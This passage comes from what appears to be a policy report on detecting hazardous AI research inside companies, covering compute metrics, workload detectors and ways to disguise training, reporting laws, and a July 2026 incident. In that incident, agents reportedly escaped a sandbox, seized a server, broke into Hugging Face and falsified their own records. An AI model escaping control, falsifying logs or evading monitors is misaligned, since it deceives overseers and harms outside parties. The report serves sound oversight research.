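Pachocki's November essay proposed a measure that might age better than individual tests. Before a new model answers any test questions, researchers can measure how well it predicts a fixed piece of text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words):

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. At 0.76, the probability is 47 percent. A gain of only ten percentage points separates the first ChatGPT from a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

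OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measures, and to stay within each one until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, included the idea in a wider proposal on 30 November to limit how far AI may surpass people. Nobody has yet proposed a figure for the first limit.

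Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on this one. The score reflects only pretraining, and reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, can make a model far more capable without changing the score. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's supporting figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

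| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining scores, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure once a limit depended on it, and that limiting pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

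Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using log-perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that, and had already listed as a weakness that the measure ignores later training. They mostly disagree about how much to rely on it. Kaplan would rather combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

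The more immediate difficulty for an oversight body is checking the numbers. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so scoring per character instead of per token would remove one of the differences. An evaluator would also need fresh text that no company had trained on, and access to each model as it was straight after pretraining, a version companies seldom release. The advantage over behavioural tests is that evaluation awareness should matter less, because a model at that stage has not yet been trained to pursue goals.

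### Open research as baseline and as cover

A monitor can compare the leading companies' products with the models that other developers publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can test a downloadable model to find out roughly what widely known methods can achieve. There is no particular reason to suspect a secret method if a company's product is only a few months ahead, but if it is a year ahead in cyberattack, for example, somebody should ask why. The comparison is rough, since the company may have more compute or better data, and none of the 16 open releases that Mozilla examined includes a full account of its training data.

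Open research can also hide dangerous work. A hazardous experiment may differ from a published one by a few lines of code, and a team asked about it can truthfully say it is using a standard technique. A company that publishes a hundred papers a month can stop publishing on one subject without anybody noticing. Its researchers can also learn from everyone else's papers without leaving a trace.

On balance, open research helps monitors, though mostly with judging whole models. It does little to expose a single experiment, which would be just as hard to detect if nobody published anything. Companies now disclose less, which leaves monitors with less published work to compare a new model with. It also makes a sudden silence a weaker warning sign, because companies are quiet about most things anyway.

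## What measurements of computing use can reveal

An experiment that never appears in a paper or a product still has to run on a computer, so many proposals for overseeing AI start with the computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concentrates on the largest projects, which occupy thousands of AI chips for months. These projects are hard to hide because they need a large building and a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the chips also come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

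Governments have already used compute as a trigger for oversight. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, reaching the threshold would take 100,000 H100s about a month.

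### How little compute an invention takes

Research can use much less computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or in their predecessors. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. Some authors supplied figures directly, and some papers gave too little information for an estimate.

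Nine of the 36 methods required a negligible number of operations. Many such methods are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers need only a few steps to confirm that the answer is unchanged. Some still require a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading one model's training over many chips, used almost no operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

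Researchers could have developed about half of the methods on eight H100s. As a share of a large developer's fleet, that is:

8 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00008, or 0.008 percent

A limit on total operations gives a similar result. About half of the methods needed no more operations than training the 2019 model GPT-2, which took roughly 10²¹. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s would take under four days to perform that many, and the whole fleet would take 25 seconds.

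The requirements are rising. Among methods that used a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, or 1 percent of the same fleet. But the fleets are growing too, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, the operations used for a typical invention would grow 16-fold in three years, and those used for a typical notable model would grow 69-fold. Although the larger amounts would make inventions easier to see, they would be harder to pick out from everything else a company does.

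Barnett counted only published successes. Failed attempts and early explorations also use compute, so the true totals are higher, but the addition is probably small relative to a large company's capacity. Even if every success at the GPT-2 level came with fifty failures of the same size, the failures would use about 1,450 chip-days, or 0.016 percent of what 100,000 chips can do in three months. Researchers working under a limit could also find ways to use less compute.

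The other gaps are harder to correct for. The catalogue contains nothing developed and kept secret by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the companies an oversight body would most want to know about. It also leaves out post-training, the later stages of training, which produced almost all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. An oversight body can therefore learn little from Barnett's figures about the methods that mattered most in those years.

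### Cheap to invent, expensive to prove

Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion seems at first to contradict Barnett's. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they removed modern features from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested made the small model only 7.9 times more efficient than an older design called an LSTM.

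Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. The researchers projected that this advantage would reach 352 times at about 10²² operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, and both matter far more at large scale than at small.

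The 352 is an extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest version of Llama 3, and a small error in the trend would change the result a lot. The general pattern has some independent support. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters with various methods switched on. One method, sparse attention, makes a model compare each word with only some of the others. It roughly halved the smaller model's efficiency but left the larger model's almost unchanged. Three other methods together made the smaller model 3.5 times more efficient and the larger one only 1.8 times. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but testing only the smaller model would have given wrong estimates of both effects on the larger one.

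The Transformer shows how the findings fit together. By Barnett's count, its inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, its value grew more with scale than that of any other invention. Inventing it took very little compute, but finding out how good it was took much more. Sanderson and colleagues similarly note that researchers often first identify scale-dependent methods in small experiments.

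Barnett thinks limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow it substantially. Both could be partly right, since a limit might leave researchers with plenty of ideas but no way to tell which would work in a large model.

An oversight body that measures computing use will usually miss the moment of invention, but it might detect a later test at scale. This helps most against a small secret laboratory, which would have to find a large cluster for the test. It helps less with a frontier developer, which already has a cluster and runs large experiments on it all the time. Some hazardous work also never needs a large test. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' experiment, for example, took less than six hours on a model the company already had.

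### Telling what a chip is doing

Workload classification means inferring what a computer is doing from signs such as power draw and memory traffic, without reading the company's code or data. In most published experiments, researchers try to tell whether a chip is training a model or only running a finished one (inference). Inference sends data through the model in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to its errors and takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. The computer then updates those numbers. Power use briefly drops during the update because the chip is mostly waiting for its memory.

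Every second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They divided the record into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and summarised each one with figures such as average power and how regularly the readings repeated. They then gave labelled examples to a random forest, a program in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a window shows training. The examples came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and included scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI.

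The program was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and teaching the program to recognise the disguises. It caught every disguise it had learned. It caught 43 to 87 percent of the hardest unfamiliar ones, which were designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the program. When training was spread over several chips, the program caught at least 99.6 percent of it, even in disguise.

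These results depend on readings that a company could falsify if it controls its own computers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of one chip. Their detector used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on AI models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. An improved detector caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time until the researchers added a rule that looked for a brief drop in power.

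Inspectors may not be allowed to attach a sensor to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their program tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The best disguise they found avoided detection in 13 percent of day-long runs, but in small trials it required 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. Other repetitive work can also cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real facility.

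*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that is trained only on recordings of a company's declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. In a test on one chip, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. But if the initial recording is incomplete or dishonest, the program can miss undeclared work without any sign that it is failing. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording, repeat it over several days and regularly test the program with work it should catch.

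| Experiment | Where the readings come from | What it tells apart | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside nine types of chip | Training and everything else | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
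| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for a simulated facility | A dominant training run and inference | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs caught within a day for the best disguise |
| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | Declared and undeclared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of time windows caught, though nobody designed the disguises to beat this program |

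In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify computing work from signals such as power use when a determined state was trying to hide that work. The four experiments since then are encouraging, but three tested single chips or small groups of chips, and the fourth was a simulation.

### Harmful and harmless training look alike

None of these experiments tried to distinguish hazardous training from harmless training, and it is hard to see how the same signals could do so. A company could train one model to repair security flaws and another to exploit them using the same code and the same number of chips, changing only the examples that the models learn from. Power readings protect trade secrets because they reveal little about what a model is learning, but an inspector would need that information. Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research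 to be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do.

A frontier developer trains models every day, so detecting training would give an inspector no new information. It would be useful if a company had promised to pause training, or to use a particular data centre only for serving customers. Even then, small experiments might go undetected. In the facility simulation, the innocent data centre was also running four small training jobs and four small adjustments to existing models. The researchers treated these as background noise, and an eight-chip experiment would not stand out from them.

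Kimpson's method seems more promising for mixed research because it can flag work of any kind. But the company has to record every type of declared work in advance, and research is largely work that nobody has done before. A laboratory running thousands of new experiments would either set off alarms constantly or have to record so many types of work that almost anything might resemble one of them. Kimpson tested only one model doing three routine tasks, and he does not know how the burden would grow with a longer list.

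### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors could instead ask the company to account for all of its chips. In compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of what each chip did and when. Inspectors check samples of the register and work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation.

The result depends on the size of the violation. A fleet of 100,000 chips provides 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 percent of that time:

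Unexplained time = 0.01 × 9,000,000 = 90,000 chip-days

The unexplained 1 percent of computing use comes to about 90,000 chip-days. Inspectors could therefore rule out a hidden training run at the old US reporting threshold, which needs about 2.9 million chip-days. But the unexplained use could still include around 3,100 experiments the size of GPT-2's training, which need about 29 chip-days each.

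Keeping the register requires no new technology. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a second set of records that the developer does not control, but no such set exists if the developer owns its data centres. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work on other computers and see whether the results match, but both sides would have to trust those computers with the company's code and models. Scher and Thiergart know of no easy way to provide such computers. But they point out that physical access can often replace advanced technology, which helps a domestic regulator with the power to enter a building.

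Cryptographic attestation would make the register harder to fake. A chip with this feature holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. An inspector can check the signature remotely and compare the software with an approved version. Some chips already have basic security features of this kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists what is still missing, including a way to confirm that a manufactured chip matches its published design and a way to identify a program that its owner has tried to obscure. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

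Attestation proves which program ran but doesn't show whether it was dangerous. Outside evaluators could still use the signed record to check that the model they tested is the one the company's staff use, which they usually can't confirm. Scher also considers letting chips run only approved models, but someone would first have to show that those models couldn't do forbidden research, and no current method can do that reliably.

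Engineers could pair a chip that lacks suitable security features with a separate secure processor that monitors the chip and stores samples of its memory. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. In June 2026 Scher still listed chip-use verification among the methods that need substantial research and development before anyone can rely on them.

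### Reviewing the largest training runs

Researchers often need a large training run to prove or exploit a new method, so inspectors could examine those runs in detail. Scher proposes that companies submit the code for all training above a certain size. A reviewer, probably an automated one, would check whether each method was already known or was irrelevant to frontier AI. This would prevent someone who made a discovery on a small secret cluster from using it on a large monitored one. Scher designed the proposal for a world in which governments had banned some AI research.

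Without a ban, new methods are normal, and a frontier developer's next large model will probably contain several. The review could still produce a short list of methods the company had not declared, and inspectors could ask where each one came from. They would start from a handful of large runs a year instead of thousands of small experiments. This approach probably makes the best use of the findings of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues, because it looks for small discoveries when they are used in expensive training runs.

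A reviewer would miss a hazardous experiment that never contributed to a large run. The code could also look ordinary if the danger came from the training data. Scher suggests reviewing the data as well, and companies already filter theirs for illegal material. But it is hard to prove to an outsider that a model was trained on a particular set of data and nothing else. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but Scher does not consider them ready. Checking a company's wider code and research plans raises other problems.

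### Reading the AI systems' own work

An AI agent working on an experiment receives written instructions, uses tools through recorded commands and often writes out its reasoning. Human researchers mostly do not leave such records, so as AI systems take over more research, monitoring programs will have more text to search for signs of hazardous work. Unlike a power reading, this text may reveal what an experiment is for.

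Many AI companies already screen their models' conversations for prohibited uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to an outsider that the screening covered everything would be much harder. An inspector would need evidence that no copy of the model was running elsewhere. Running a model takes few chips, so even a small unmonitored cluster could run a copy. Attestation might eventually help provide this evidence for declared chips, but not for chips that inspectors don't know about.

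The text can also mislead, because users and models can phrase hazardous work so that it looks harmless. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified parts of their own records, and in one of OpenAI's later incidents, an AI grader did not consistently flag what an agent had done. A screening program that looked for "AI research" at a frontier developer would raise an enormous number of correct but useless alarms. It would have to look for something narrower, such as attempts to weaken a monitor or improve a model's cyberattack skills, but legitimate safety researchers do both.

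Even so, a company could begin this kind of screening now, using software it mostly already has, and an oversight body could ask to see samples of what the software flagged and what it passed. At companies where AI already writes most of the code, the screening would cover a large part of the research. It would miss anything people did by hand, and a team with something to hide might go back to working by hand.

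### How thresholds wear out

Rules based on compute need a threshold, and algorithmic progress steadily undermines it. If a better method lets a developer train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, a model that once needed a report can slip under the line. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. Over three years, a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations would need:

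At 3 times a year: 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

At 60 times a year: 10²⁶ ÷ 60³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁰

The second figure is about half of what it took to train GPT-2. The range is too wide for a legislature to sensibly set a schedule in law for lowering the threshold. A regulator would have to keep testing models just below the threshold and lower it when they became too capable.

Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the faster rates, at least for small projects. They estimate that, at a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in roughly a decade, or around 1.3-fold a year. Much of the rapid progress that others measured may have been available only to developers with growing budgets. If so, powerful models will not reach very small clusters as quickly as the faster rates imply. But the study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major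 source of new abilities.

Thresholds can fail in other ways too. Developers may learn to train one model across many separate clusters, each too small to be monitored. A regulator could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, but either measure would affect many more people not involved in frontier AI. A company can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't increase the total computing used for training.

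Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The timing therefore matters, because if a dangerous model's training stayed below the threshold, a monitor that watched only large clusters would be unlikely to detect the model afterwards.

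## Reports that the law requires

Measurements of computing use reveal little about an experiment's purpose. The company usually knows the purpose, so a government can require it to report. California has required reports from the largest AI developers since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, have applied since August 2025.

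The three state laws share much of their wording. They cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They aim to prevent "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

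The table lists the duties most relevant to work inside a company. The California and New York entries are based on the legal texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entries are based on a law firm's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

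| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services (15-day report); police or another suitable authority (24-hour report) | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
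| New York RAISE Act | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Same as California | The same office (72-hour report); police or another suitable authority (24-hour report) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
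| New York RAISE Act | Developing or operating a frontier model in the state | Company names, addresses, owners and contacts | The same office | Before starting, then every two years | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summaries | Emergency management agency | At regular intervals | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Incident report | The agency and the attorney general (72-hour report); police or a public safety authority (24-hour report) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
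| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit, from 2028 | Whether the developer substantially complied, and where it did not | The agency, the attorney general and, with redactions, the public | 30 days after the developer receives it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Putting a model with "systemic risk" on the market | Detailed report on the model and its risks | AI Office | When the model goes on the market | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
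| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident at any stage of such a model's life | Incident report | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Same as above |

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Fines are for breaking the Act itself.

### How much the summaries leave to the company

The summaries of internal-use risks matter most for detection, because they cover models that nobody outside the company can examine. But the developer decides most of what goes into them, because the laws require a summary of any assessment it makes without setting a minimum standard for assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such rules reward a company for assessing less. Each developer writes its own safety framework but must follow what it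 publishes, so it cannot quietly drop a test that it has promised to run.

Kwon and Casper found similar discretion elsewhere in the California and New York laws. Developers must describe how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. An experimental model can gradually become an everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, though the company considered each change too small to report. The next summary should mention the difference, but the regulator will receive only the company's conclusions, not the underlying test results.

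The laws also miss small experiments that don't involve a frontier model, such as a team's trial of a new training method on eight chips or Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' search for poisons. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

California's law lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. This permission does not cover internal-use summaries, so even a worrying one may not reach them. New York's office may share both kinds of document. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since these summaries are among the most likely places for a national security problem to appear first.

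Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on the system's work or runs it with reduced safeguards. The regulator would still have to take the company's word for that. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also suggest continuous logs that regulators can inspect. Similar oversight exists in other industries. US nuclear plants have resident inspectors, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

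### Research under the EU Act

New York exempts academic research at universities, but neither its law nor California's exempts research at companies. The EU AI Act excludes some company research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before the AI goes on the market or into service.

Kwon and Casper read both exclusions narrowly. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, so the pre-market exclusion seems to end once a company starts relying on the system internally. The scientific exclusion would cover a model built to study how deception arises, for example, but not one that speeds up the company's commercial development.

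It is less clear whether the Act covers general-purpose models used inside a company, because the duties on them begin when a provider puts the model on the market. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Using a model internally usually means connecting it to tools and company computers, so Kwon and Casper think most internal models in working use would count as on the market.

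The same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The limits of the exemption are untested. A company could argue that a model doing research for next year's model is not essential to anything it sells today, and a regulator could reply that the model has systemic risk and so does not qualify.

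The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches that level or the provider learns that it will, so a notice could arrive before training ends. The detailed report comes only when the model goes on the market. Before that, according to Kwon and Casper, the regulator mainly sees the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

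The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These powers go well beyond those in the state laws. But each request has to specify the information wanted, so the powers will work best when an incident or an inconsistency has already given officials a lead.

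### Whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the July break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

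The remaining category, which does not require harm, applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July. Deception was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, so it probably did not count as designed to provoke deception. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet.

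In late August, after the hearing, METR published its finding that agents had falsified parts of their own records. That finding makes it easier to argue that the incident involved deception. The incident therefore came closer to the reporting threshold than Snow's answer suggests, though it might still not have met the condition about catastrophic risk.

Other accounts made the law seem narrower than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only evaluations meant to provoke the deception. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, described the threshold as death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omitted deception, the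 only category that the incident could plausibly fit.

The high threshold was deliberate. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those causing actual harm, made the internal-use assessments confidential, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. After the hearing, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

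OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under the Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt and the model is never released. One of the models involved was already on sale, so the case does not show how the EU rules treat a purely internal model. The notice also does not prove that OpenAI thought it was required to send one. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

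A mandatory report to California would have needed only the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualified and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. The company's answer to the last question would have revealed the sightings in May.

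GovAI recommends extending the rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This change could have made a difference in this case. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. Under New York's 72-hour limit, a report on that discovery would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 20 July, when the two companies were already comparing findings. An early report would have helped only if an official had understood the discovery better than OpenAI's incident leaders did.

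Companies may resist reporting near misses because each report could become evidence against them. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, because investigators can do little without the logs.

### Federal demands for information

No federal law fills these gaps. CNA reported in September 2026 that US law does not generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a worrying laboratory test result would rarely qualify.

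The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads the public about its safety, for example by concealing a known weakness. It can also order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. The FTC could ask similar questions about internal models, but it would have to know what to ask, and its experience is in consumer protection rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

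Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. By then, California's attorney general had announced an investigation of the hack. Investigators can usually compel a company to produce documents, so an investigation is a better source of detail than the incident report. However, it begins only once the incident is known.

Several federal bills would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would ban companies that do not comply from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could run a powerful internal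 model for years in breach of the law, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

Another bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A further proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions. In mid-September, CNA reported that these proposals were still before Congress.

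### What a fuller report would contain

None of the laws specifies in much detail what a company should disclose about its internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures in four categories and answer the likely objections in each.

| Category | Examples | Objection | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on AI research tasks, share of computing that goes to internal models | Reveals strategy and coming products, and could push competitors to race | Tell regulators first and publish later, and replace exact computing figures with broad summaries |
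| Usage | Tasks, hours without human steering, share of changes to the training system that an expert reviews | Reveals valuable working methods and may attract bad publicity | Publish a general description and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for misbehaviour | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, to evade the safeguards | Publish how the company trains models to behave, and share the details of safeguards through secure channels |
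| Governance | Forbidden uses, staff with access, planned responses to worrying behaviour | Exposes weak procedures, and may discourage companies from examining themselves | Publish summaries and keep outside reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The reports would start with four items: what behaviour the company monitors and how it would respond, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, what safety measures are in place, and how much of the work on the training system a human expert reviews. All four are sensible choices for judging whether a company is careful, but the comparison with public models is by far the most useful for detecting dangerous capability research, because only it would directly reveal a new hazardous ability.

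The remedies address the risks from competitors and thieves better than the risk of embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. But regulators need to be able to reach that conclusion, so the objection about embarrassment deserves less weight than the others.

### Measuring how much research AI does

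Ordinary business records can reveal a lot about automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much research AI systems are doing and whether people can still oversee it.

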